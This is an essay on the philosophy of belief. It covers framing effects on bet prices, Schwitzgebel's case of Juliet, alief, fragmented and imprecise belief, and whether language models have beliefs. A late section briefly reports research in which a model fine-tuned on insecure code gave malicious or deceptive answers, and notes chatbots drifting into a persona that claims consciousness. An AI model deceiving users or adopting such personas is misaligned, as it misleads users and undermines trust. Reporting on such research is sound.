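Framing can seriously distort the credences inferred from de Finetti's prices. Suppose again that the woman's credence in rain is 0.6, and that she values gains and losses by their square roots. She would swap a ticket that pays $100 if it rains for $36. On another day her friend hands her $100 that she must give back if it stays dry. Her 0.4 chance of losing $100 counts for −0.4 × 10 = −4 units, which is as bad as a certain loss of $16, so she would swap this arrangement for $84. In both cases she ends up with $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, but dividing her price by $100 gives a credence of 0.36 under the first description and 0.84 under the second. Real people's values probably curve less sharply, so the gap would be smaller.

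Comparing bets with equal prizes, such as a ticket on rain and a ticket on a coin toss, avoids the problem. Whether she stands to win or lose $100 makes no difference, because the sum is the same for both bets. Equal prizes should also prevent most preference reversals, since a large prize can't raise one price more than the other. Her friend can repeat each comparison within a session to estimate how often she makes a mistake. Equal prizes don't solve the problem Heath and Tversky found, which is that people like to bet on subjects they know about.

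Davidson's evidence consists of attitudes to sentences, and wording affects those too. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% of another group said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger difference. An interpreter who translates "forbid" as "not allow" will find that many people contradict themselves. A more charitable translation takes forbidding something to mean taking active steps against it, which makes the two answers compatible. The interpreter could similarly suppose that, in the disease problem, people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". To test this, he could tell them that exactly 200 will live and exactly 400 will die. If the difference persists, he has found some irrationality that a different translation can't remove.

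Judgements sometimes shift even when the words stay the same. In a 1936 study, people agreed more strongly that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing" when they thought Thomas Jefferson had said it than when they thought Lenin had. Klein and colleagues found the same kind of difference with a quotation they attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. In the 1936 study, the name may have affected what people took "rebellion" to mean. If so, they held the same sentence true to different degrees because it expressed different propositions, and Davidson's interpreter would have to work out what they had in mind before attributing a change of belief.

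Lewis's interpreter can't dismiss framing as a defect of a few individuals, because it is common among people, so she has to include it in her account of what their inner states typically do. No credences and utilities for the final outcomes will make both of Karl's answers to the disease problem reasonable. She can still say that he believes what the experimenter told him about the disease, since both answers fit that belief, and attribute the inconsistency to his desires. She can treat preference reversals similarly, because people reverse their preferences even when they know the exact chances of winning.

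Changes between sessions are less of a problem for Lewis, who asks what Karl believes and wants at a particular time. If Karl chooses differently on Tuesday and Friday, an interpreter can attribute different desires to him on the two days. To do so, the interpreter needs to know how Karl would have chosen if asked again on Tuesday. Birnbaum's method of asking twice in one sitting is about as close as an experimenter can get to finding out.

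## What does someone believe whose responses vary?

The people in Birnbaum's experiment drifted from one preference to another over several sessions, but other people respond in conflicting ways for years. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She finds the case for equality compelling and defends it sincerely and often. But on the first day of term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more if a black student makes it, and this bias affects her marking. When she helps to hire an office manager, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

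Whether Juliet is in a debate or a classroom has no bearing on whether the races are equally intelligent, so the setting is an irrelevant cue for this belief. But each kind of response she gives need not change with the setting. She always argues for equality, while her first impressions usually go against it.

In a mild version of the umbrella case, blue paper lowers the woman's price from $60 to $45 and changes nothing else. In a scattered version, her price, her packing and her remarks each depend on a different irrelevant cue.

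### No fact of the matter

Crediting Juliet with a belief helps people predict what she will do. It shouldn't help if, as the instability argument concludes, there is no fact about what she believes. Schwitzgebel imagines one black student advising another about whether to take Juliet's class. If the adviser says that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people, the other student will have a good idea of what to expect. Someone preparing to debate Juliet would do better to hear that she believes in equality.

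The same test counts against this answer in the mild umbrella case but not in the scattered one, where attributing any belief about rain to the woman would not help predict what she does.

### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel says that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He compares her to his computer, which is nearly always stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, but he shouldn't tell that to a friend who wants to print her dissertation. The most careful way to describe the computer is to specify when it is likely to crash. Similarly, the most careful way to describe Juliet is to specify in which respects she acts and reacts like someone who believes the races are equally intelligent.

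On this answer, step 4 doesn't follow, since there are still plenty of facts about Juliet's attitude. Schwitzgebel could call the woman in the mild case a believer. He could say that the scattered woman is in between believing and not believing, but this would add little to saying that there is no fact about what she believes, since either way one would only list her dispositions.

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, gives a practical reason not to simply choose whichever of "believes" and "doesn't believe" fits better. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who says with passion that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as professors. Daniel corners a busser in a diner to tell him that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and both of them can hear how false it sounds. Schwitzgebel thinks that when the facts allow more than one classification,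 we should choose the one that reflects what we care about. If sincere agreement were enough for belief, people like Daniel could feel too comfortable about themselves. This is a reason to use the word "belief" in a certain way, but it gives us no new predictions about what Daniel will do.

Evidence against this answer is hard to find, because almost any mixture of responses can count as in between. Calling someone in between implies only that neither "yes" nor "no" will serve every purpose, and any more specific prediction comes from the list of dispositions. Schwitzgebel does say in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) that he would abandon dispositionalism, the more general view, if cognitive scientists found the particular structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

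### Does Juliet believe what she judges?

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet simply believes in equality. Schwitzgebel reports that both connect belief with our thoughtful, rational responses. Gendler calls the state behind our habitual and automatic responses "alief". On this view, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Her first impressions of students don't help determine what she believes, so step 1 is false.

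Gendler argues that belief responds to evidence and alief doesn't. A visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may sincerely say that she is safe while she trembles and sweats. If the staff told her that the glass had cracked, she would immediately stop saying so, but their assurances that the glass is sound don't stop her trembling. Zimmerman points to how we criticise people. If a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or to argue with him about where the bin is.

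If the argument is right, a person's considered judgements will change as soon as her evidence does, while her other responses lag behind. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that judgements often lag too. A teenager may ignore what his parents say about the job market but believe the same thing when his friends say it. A meat-eater may dismiss every report of cruelty until he visits a slaughterhouse. Deliberation doesn't always improve judgements, either. In a 1999 experiment that Marley-Payne cites, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game were less accurate than those who didn't.

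Habits can also respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel notes that when he starts parking in a new place, he may set off in the right direction after work without thinking. He also suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence against it appeared. So sensitivity to evidence doesn't neatly separate Juliet's judgements from the rest of her responses.

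Some of Juliet's biased responses are also judgements, such as that this applicant is less capable or that this student isn't very bright. If those judgements count as beliefs, she believes that the races are equal while believing of one black student after another that he is below average. The trembling visitor, by contrast, still reasons as though she is safe, and her trembling is a narrow exception. Schwitzgebel agrees that someone in her position believes the glass will hold.

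In the mild umbrella case, someone who agreed with Gendler could say that the woman believes rain is 60% likely and has an alief about blue paper. Suppose a new forecast puts the chance of rain at 90%. If the alief takes $15 off whatever she judges the ticket to be worth, she will now pay $90 on white and $75 on blue. If her blue price stays at $45, habit alone is setting it. But if we have to posit a new alief for every new forecast, the theory only describes her prices. The scattered woman is a harder case because even her sincere remarks vary with an irrelevant cue, so there is no steady judgement to identify with her belief.

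David Hunter takes the opposite view to Gendler's. He would say that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, as a smoker can be from his desire for a cigarette. Schwitzgebel would choose this view if he had to pick one side, because it fits more of Juliet's daily life. He rejects it because it leaves out the side she takes in arguments and how she assesses the evidence. Hunter also has to deny that her arguments express belief, although they are among her steadiest responses.

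### Different beliefs for different tasks

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis says he used to believe that a street in Princeton and a nearby railway were roughly parallel, and also that one ran roughly north–south and the other roughly east–west. He hadn't noticed the conflict because he used different beliefs on different occasions. Andy Egan develops the idea that a person can have information that is available for some purposes and not for others. Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga propose that, when we say what information someone has, we should also say in which circumstances she can use it. For example, a man may be able to type his PIN at a cash machine but unable to tell his wife what it is.

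This answer rejects step 2, because a belief can be real even if it guides only some of what a person does. Juliet might have one belief that guides her arguments and another that guides her marking. If so, new information should affect all the tasks guided by the same belief. For example, if the belief that guides her marking also guides her first impressions, and a vivid example of a brilliant black scientist changes her marking, it should change her first impressions too.

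We would also expect the conflict to disappear once Juliet notices it. Lewis corrected his map of Princeton when he saw that his beliefs about it couldn't all be true. But Juliet may have known about her bias for years, so she isn't simply failing to put two pieces of information together. A defender of divided belief has to explain what keeps them apart.

Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in at least some such cases, a person's degree of belief changes with the context. Juliet would be confident of racial equality during a debate and much less confident in class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He also imagines her marking a black student's essay in favour of racial equality, where she agrees with the conclusion and underrates the essay at the same moment. Rowbottom's suggestion doesn't allow for this, but divided belief does, since judging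 a conclusion and marking an essay are different tasks.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that dividing beliefs explains anything. He argues that when philosophers talk about fragments of belief in such cases, "fragment" doesn't usually refer to anything psychological. His objection is strongest when the fragments multiply, as when Davidson's divided mind needed a separate part for each colour of paper. In the scattered case, the woman would need two beliefs for pricing, two for packing and two for talking. These six fragments would account for six facts about her behaviour, which an observer could have written down without mentioning belief.

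### An imprecise credence, or a precise one with errors

Some philosophers think a credence can be a range rather than a single number. The woman's credence in rain might run from 0.45 to 0.6, with no number in that range more correct than the others. On a common version of this view, she should be willing to buy a $100 rain ticket for $45 or less and to sell it for $60 or more. At prices in between, her credence doesn't determine what she should do. De Finetti's procedure requires her to name one price anyway, and the colour of the paper may influence which one she names. So step 2 fails on this answer too, because her price can change with the paper while her credence stays the same.

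It also gives her a new excuse if a $1 bonus doesn't persuade her to buy the ticket at $50. Someone exactly indifferent at that price would buy to get the bonus. But the bonus only lowers her effective price to $49, which is still within her range.

Her friend could test this by asking separately for the most she would pay and the least she would accept. Here is what we would expect on three accounts of her.

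| | White: most she would pay | White: least she would accept | Blue: most she would pay | Blue: least she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credence, from 0.45 to 0.6 | $45 | $60 | $45 | $60 |
| A credence of 0.6 around white paper and 0.45 around blue | $60 | $60 | $45 | $45 |
| One credence of 0.55, with random errors | $55 on average | $55 on average | $55 on average | $55 on average |

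People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, so her friend should also ask what she would pay and accept for a ticket on a fair coin toss. If the gap between her buying and selling prices is as large for the coin as for rain, we can't infer anything from it about her credence in rain.

An imprecise credence is less plausible for Juliet. We would expect someone with a wide range to hesitate when asked whether the races are equally intelligent, but Juliet doesn't. Moore and Botterill, who discuss a version of her case that concerns beauty, point out that she isn't merely 70% confident that the races are equal. A range doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which responses go with its higher end and which with its lower end, and a student choosing a class would want to know that.

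The remaining possibility in the table is that a person has one steady credence and expresses it with errors. Someone who holds this view can reject step 1 if she thinks responses are only effects of the credence, or step 2 if she thinks the credence is a disposition that sometimes misfires. Either way, random errors should go in both directions. Suppose a colleague re-marks some of the essays Juliet has marked, without knowing who wrote them. If her marks differed from his only at random, she would give lower marks than he did to 16 or more of 20 essays by black students about 0.6% of the time. If that happened, and she gave lower marks than he did to only about half of the essays by white students, we could rule out random error.

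We could still say that Juliet believes in equality and makes systematic errors, but we would need a reason to treat her arguments as expressing her belief and her marking as the error. A true-and-error model, which counts contradictions within a session as slips, wouldn't provide that reason, because it assumes that she is answering the same question each time.

### Do stored representations explain more?

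Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that dispositionalists only describe what representationalists can explain. Schwitzgebel summarises two of their arguments in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). If a belief is a stored representation, retrieving it can cause a person to act. This would also explain why people can say most of what they believe, since speech and belief would draw on the same store.

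They also discuss sorting cards. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that aren't diamonds and aren't hearts, even though these are the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second instruction gives people a representation with two negations, which take extra time to process. A dispositionalist can add slowness to the list of dispositions people have when given the second instruction, but that doesn't explain why they are slower.

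Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that Juliet has two conflicting beliefs in separate stores. Her planning and speech draw on the egalitarian one, while the racist one affects her less deliberate behaviour. This is a representationalist version of divided belief, and it rejects step 1 because it holds that what she stores fixes what she believes. The view also separates failing to store something from failing to retrieve it. Moore and Botterill use this distinction to explain how someone gradually forgets an old friend's name. The name stays stored but becomes harder to retrieve, so at first he can recall it with effort, and later he can only pick it out of a list.

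One can test whether the woman's prices vary because she sometimes fails to retrieve the forecast. Suppose blue paper stops her from retrieving it. If her friend asks her what the forecast was just before she prices a blue ticket, she should answer correctly and then pay $60. If she answers correctly but still pays $45, retrieval isn't the problem. Similarly, if Juliet's bias remains when she has just been defending racial equality, she isn't failing to retrieve her egalitarian belief.

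Schwitzgebel agrees that deeper explanations are better when we can get them, but thinks that representationalists oversimplify the mind. He compares them to someone who insists that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", since otherwise nothing would explain why extraverts act as they do. Something in the brain must explain their behaviour, but it needn't resemble a switch. He allows that people might always have a representation of what they believe, but he doesn't want to define belief as having one before anyone has found such a representation.

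He also denies that conflicting representations would be conflicting beliefs. A person can't have all the dispositions of someone who believes in equality and all those of someone who believes in inequality, just as she can't be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert. Mandelbaum, who defines belief by storage, thinks that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will store that claim and so believe it, even though you immediately reject it. Anyone who wants beliefs to predict what people say and do should find this hard to accept.

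In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel adds what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification, the problem of saying which representations are supposed to cause behaviour. The woman who packs an umbrella might be acting on a representation that it will rain, that it will probably rain tomorrow, that it will rain in town after lunch, or something else. If these contents can differ in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion possible contents. Representationalists seem committed to saying that some particular ones led her to pack the umbrella, and nobody knows how to find out which.

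One of Moore and Botterill's two replies to Schwitzgebel is that the label "in between" hides differences between cases. They treat the forgotten name as a problem of access, and the man who believes in God in church but not in the seminar room as having conflicting beliefs. Juliet, on their account, consciously believes that all races are equally beautiful, but a state outside her consciousness makes her respond more warmly to conventional white beauty. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex avoid obstacles that they say they can't see.

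The comparison suits their Juliet better than Schwitzgebel's. If their Juliet's pulse quickens at a photograph, the reaction might come from a part of her mind she has no access to. But when Schwitzgebel's Juliet decides that an applicant isn't very capable, she is making a conscious judgement and may be able to give reasons for it.

Moore and Botterill's other reply extends their point that people with the same belief may act quite differently. Socrates believed that the cup contained hemlock, yet he drank it. They think a belief is information, and they say that defining it by what people typically do is like defining the distance between two towns by the journey time, which depends on how one travels. This is a good objection to giving each belief its own stereotype, but it is weaker against Lewis, whose interpreter would also consider how much Socrates wanted to obey the law.

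Moore and Botterill are closer to Schwitzgebel on Juliet than they sound. They say that having a representation doesn't settle what she "really" believes, and that what she believes can be vague. They disagree with him mainly about whether a theory of belief should explain her dispositions or only describe them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, tell readers who want to keep "belief" for what people endorse on reflection to read "information" instead. Psychologists still have to find out how the mind organises what it stores, whichever word they use.

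### How much does each answer rule out?

Suppose an observer watches Juliet in ten situations, four that call for a considered judgement and six that call for a quick reaction. Each time, he records whether her response fits the belief that the races are equally intelligent or the belief that they aren't. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records, and some answers to the question of what Juliet believes are compatible with far more of them than other answers are.

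| Account of Juliet | Records it allows |
|---|---|
| One belief, with no errors | 2 |
| Two beliefs, one for judgements and one for reactions | 4 |
| One belief, with at most one error | 22 |
| One belief that guides judgements, and aliefs that may differ for each reaction | 128 |
| In between, for any mixed record | 1,022 |
| Two beliefs, with the observer deciding afterwards which one guided each response | 1,024 |

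The claim that there is no fact about what Juliet believes fits any record of her responses. So does the claim that her credence ranges from 0 to 1. An account based on stored representations also fits any record if an observer can add a new representation, or a new barrier to retrieving one, whenever she does something unexpected. Any of these accounts could be true, but a record that fits one of them isn't evidence for it, because any other record would have fitted too. The in-between answer fits nearly as many records, although this matters less to Schwitzgebel, who means it as a description and not as an explanation of how she will respond.

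An account with one belief for judgements and another for reactions is much easier to refute, and it probably fails for Juliet as Schwitzgebel describes her. Her immediate disgust at blatant racism is a reaction that favours equality, while her doubts about particular applicants are judgements that go against it. An observer might cover both exceptions by saying instead that one belief guides what she thinks about race in general and the other guides what she thinks about individuals. To find out whether this revision does more than fit the behaviour he has already seen, he would have to use it to predict something new, such as how she will react to a racist joke about one of her students.

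## Can a language model's outputs count as evidence of belief?

An observer can judge what Juliet believes from her face, her marking and her hiring decisions, as well as from her arguments. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, he usually has only text. Suppose he asks whether it will rain tomorrow and the chatbot replies, "Probably, so take an umbrella." The reply looks like assent to a sentence, together with advice that fits it. Whether it is evidence of a belief depends partly on how the system produced it.

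### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a long series of layers, where a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The result is a probability for every possible next token. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The text the model works from is called its context window, and it includes any instructions from the company, the user's messages and the model's own earlier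 replies. The weights don't change during a conversation, so answers can differ only because of the context window or chance in picking tokens. A stray remark several pages back can therefore affect the model's answer to a question about rain.

A language model asked for the chance of rain as a percentage might give the token "60" a probability of 0.9. The 0.9 is about which token comes next, not about the weather. If the model has a credence in rain at all, 0.6 is a better candidate.

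Engineers set the weights by training the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing. They then fine-tune it, for instance by having people rate its replies and adjusting the weights to make highly rated replies more likely.

### The case from behaviour

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). Their criterion, quoted by Smolin and Wilder in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman think that a chatbot in a given conversation tends to act as if it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets.

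Suppose a user pastes in a forecast of rain and mentions that he hates getting wet. If the chatbot believes the forecast and wants to help, it should tell him to pack an umbrella, hold off watering the garden and book an indoor table for lunch. An observer can predict this advice without working through the calculations that produce it. As with Dennett's woman preparing for a hurricane, the belief connects replies that would otherwise seem unrelated.

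This may seem to make belief too easy to have, so Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. An interpretationist would call this a belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as admitting that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Congdon complains that the term doesn't distinguish today's models from ELIZA, a basic chatbot from the 1960s.

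An interpretationist can distinguish ELIZA from a modern chatbot by comparing explanations of their behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that Dennett attributes beliefs to a system only where they explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A few programmed rules explain what ELIZA does, but nobody can yet explain a modern chatbot's advice about umbrellas by listing its weights.

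Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue from dispositionalism. They use Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. They apply this to language agents, programs that combine a model with files for storing observations and plans. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its observations in plain English, and the program fed important entries back into the model, which wrote a plan for the day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

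They suggest that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory file, together with the dispositions that come with having it there. If someone added "Dogs are made of paper" to the file, a dispositionalist would check whether the agent acted on it, for example by keeping its dog out of the rain, before calling it a belief. They conclude that language agents have beliefs on every viable theory that counts only dispositions to act and to think. Schwitzgebel also counts feelings. If agents aren't conscious, they never feel surprised to find the fridge empty, for example, so on his view they are at most in between believing and not believing.

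The argument is weaker for a chatbot that has no memory file and can only reply. It shows fewer of the dispositions that usually go with a belief, and those it does show all involve producing text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask both whether the model has dispositions to act and whether it has internal representations.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

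Engineers are close to the position of Lewis's all-knowing interpreter, because they can read every number in a model, change one and run it again. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, hopes to use such access to keep a log of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. He says that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents an earthquake, we still need to know whether it believes one has happened or has one as a goal. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he uses a broader sense of "attitude", in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

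Herrmann and Levinstein look more specifically for an internal mark by which the model sorts sentences into true and false and which it uses to produce its output. To find one, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, but not the sentence, and tries to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true. This is like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she has just read. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

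The first standard is accuracy. On settled questions the model ought to know about, most of the verdicts should be true, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to the principle of charity. It can't be the only standard, because true sentences on settled questions are also the ones that are easy to check online, and a probe could be detecting that instead. One early probe was right more than 80% of the time about common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had probably been detecting something other than truth.

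Coherence requires that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict, that credences roughly obey the laws of probability, and that the method also works on sentences joined by "and". Coherence is also not enough, because a marker of what is true in some imaginary world could be just as coherent.

Under the standard of uniformity, the same mark should work for sentences about cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for our convenience. Without uniformity, we couldn't trust a probe on questions whose answers we don't already know.

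The last standard is use, meaning that the model's internal mark for true or false must affect its answers. To test this, researchers tell the model that it is raining and ask whether someone who wants to stay dry should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then alter the model's internal numbers so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is marked as false. If the answer changes to the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the mark, but if the answer stays the same, it may not have been.

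A representationalist has good reason to want these standards. Coherence and use test whether the mark can serve as a premise in reasoning and a guide to action, and uniformity tests whether one kind of state plays these roles for every subject. The standards also help with a weakness in her account of Juliet, which could fit any behaviour if an observer were free to add stored representations afterwards. If researchers choose a probe before they look at new sentences, their account can turn out to be wrong.

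Herrmann and Levinstein say that if nothing in a model meets their standards, attributing beliefs to it would be much less helpful. An interpretationist need not agree, because if Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has beliefs regardless of what is in his head, a model could have them too, even if its internal workings are disorganised.

### Bets without stakes

De Finetti's procedure relies on the woman's wish not to lose money, and so does a scoring rule, which doesn't require a friend to trade with. Under the Brier rule, if she announces a credence of *x*, she receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her credence is 0.6, announcing 0.6 earns her 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = $0.76 on average, while announcing 0.9 earns her 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = $0.67.

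Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model can't receive the money, and might not care about money even if it had a bank account. If it doesn't care, then like the Zen monk, it has no more reason to announce 0.6 than 0.9.

Elliott replied by imagining that the monk is given a desire for soup. This would be hard to arrange with a person, but an experimenter can write a desire into a model's context window. Smolin and Wilder do this by stating the payoffs of a bet in the prompt, and they found that a single inferred credence predicts the choices of the most capable models well. In such a bet, the model stands to lose success at the task it has been given. Unlike Ramsey, the interpreter then has a desire he can count on, if fine-tuning has made the model follow instructions reliably.

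The instruction could still alter the estimate of rain that the interpreter wants to measure, because it is part of the model's context window. A friend's sudden eagerness to bet might alter a person's estimate in the same way. The interpreter also has to let the model supply the probability. If the prompt gives the chance of rain as 60%, a correct choice shows only that the model can do the arithmetic, just as a student can solve a problem about Karl's bet without sharing Karl's opinion of the weather.

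The actions of language agents give better evidence of belief than bets do. If the agent in the Smallville simulation plans its party outdoors when its file says that rain is likely, it risks the goal that explains the rest of its behaviour. This is evidence against its believing the forecast, whether or not it cares about money.

### Imitation, role-play and politeness

Perhaps the model outputs "It will probably rain" only because people often write that after such a forecast. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model doesn't really know anything, since it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and as a by-product we track the truth about some things. Similarly, a model might predict text better by keeping track of where New Orleans is.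 This reply shows that a system trained to predict text could have beliefs, but we still need the four standards to judge whether any does.

A subtler version of the worry compares models to libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this comparison against the objection that models produce new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from. They have more difficulty with cases where a model seems to refer to something new, because there is no earlier text about that thing from which the sentence could inherit its reference.

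Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, puts the question in terms of reasons. A person usually answers a question because she thinks the asker wants to know. For an interpretationist, a model has such reasons if its answers fit them well enough. A representationalist would want to find those reasons inside the model, causing its answers.

Role-play raises a different problem. Congdon points out that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". He concludes that they are predictions of what a character would say, not psychological states. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats learning from a chatbot as learning from fiction. A reader can pick up facts about London from a detective novel, even though its narrator doesn't exist and so believes nothing.

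An actor says different things when a director gives him a part, but his beliefs stay the same. To tell whether a model's beliefs have changed, we should look at what it does outside the part. Suppose a user asks a model to play a man who is certain of sunshine, then asks whether to cancel a real picnic. If the model's advice follows the forecast, the certainty belonged to the part. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. They also cite a finding that a chatbot playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a belief instilled by training carried over to other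 roles, so some beliefs may span several parts.

Politeness is harder to rule out, because fine-tuning rewards replies that people like. Suppose the forecast is for rain and the user writes, "It's going to be lovely tomorrow, isn't it?" If the chatbot agrees but then includes an umbrella in his packing list, its agreement looks merely polite, like that of the employee who nods along in the meeting. If it leaves the umbrella out, his remark has affected the advice as well as the reply. That change could still be reasonable, since he may have seen a later forecast. The observer can check by having the user add that he hasn't looked at one.

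These tests are needed only if we are willing to take a model's outputs as signs of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we should not rule this out from the start. It holds that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason, and that we should be more cautious about attributing consciousness. The view about belief seems right, provided that people look for such evidence.

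Lewis's account is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what is typical of a believer's kind, and it is unclear what kind a chatbot belongs to. The kind might be all language models, all copies of one trained model, or only those conversations in which that model behaves as a helpful assistant. The choice matters because, according to evidence Beckmann and Butlin cite, a model's internal mark for truth can depend on which character the model has adopted. We can't use what is typical of people instead, since models don't share our brains or our evolutionary history. A follower of Lewis can reply that copies of one model have exactly the same weights, which makes them more alike than any two human beings. But this identifies the kind only if we already know that the believer is the model and not some character it adopts.

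### Who would the believer be?

One trained model can take part in many conversations at once. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers doesn't think we talk to the model itself, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit any single set of beliefs. The hardware is no better a candidate, since servers in New York, Texas and California might produce successive replies in one conversation, and each server handles many conversations at the same time.

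That leaves the instance, which is the model together with one particular text in its context window. The text grows as the conversation continues. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. If a company switches to another model halfway through a conversation, the instance changes but the thread continues, so for Chalmers the user is still talking to the same thing.

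Beckmann and Butlin think the switch brings in a new mind. As a model writes, it stores internal states for each earlier token and draws on them through attention. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A state representing "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of the line. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, and might have finished with "habit". A belief the first model had formed but not expressed could be lost in the same way.

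They also take personas seriously. A persona is a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of the unrelated questions they asked it. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers. A conversation can also change the persona. If a user keeps asking a chatbot about its own experience, the chatbot may gradually change from a helpful assistant into a character that claims to be conscious. Chalmers calls this character Aura.

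Beckmann and Butlin altered the stored states from earlier replies in such a conversation without changing the text. They asked "who are you?" ten times. Each time, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original states and a "language model" with the altered ones. The experiment was small and used a single model, but it suggests that the persona depends on more than the visible text.

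They therefore add two more candidates for the believer. One is the part of a single conversation in which a given persona is active. The other is whatever in the trained model produces that persona. On this second option, Aura is one mind however many conversations it appears in. Here is how three pairs of conflicting answers about tomorrow's rain would be classified under each candidate.

| Who the believer is | The assistant persona gives conflicting answers in two conversations | The assistant and Aura conflict in one conversation | The answer changes after a switch to another model |
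|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One believer | One believer | Two believers |
| The instance | Two believers | One believer | Two believers |
| The thread | Two believers | One believer | One believer |
| A persona within one instance | Two believers | Two believers | Two believers |
| A persona across all of a model's conversations | One believer | Two believers | Two believers |

For the first pair, Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users giving Aura credible but incompatible pieces of news. If Aura is one mind, it believes something and its opposite at once. They think this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. This is a fair answer when the conversations contain different evidence. But if both contain the same forecast, and one user merely mentions blue paper, the evidence can't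 explain the difference, and Aura is an unstable believer if it is one mind. If each instance is a separate believer, Aura's answers come from two stable believers who disagree.

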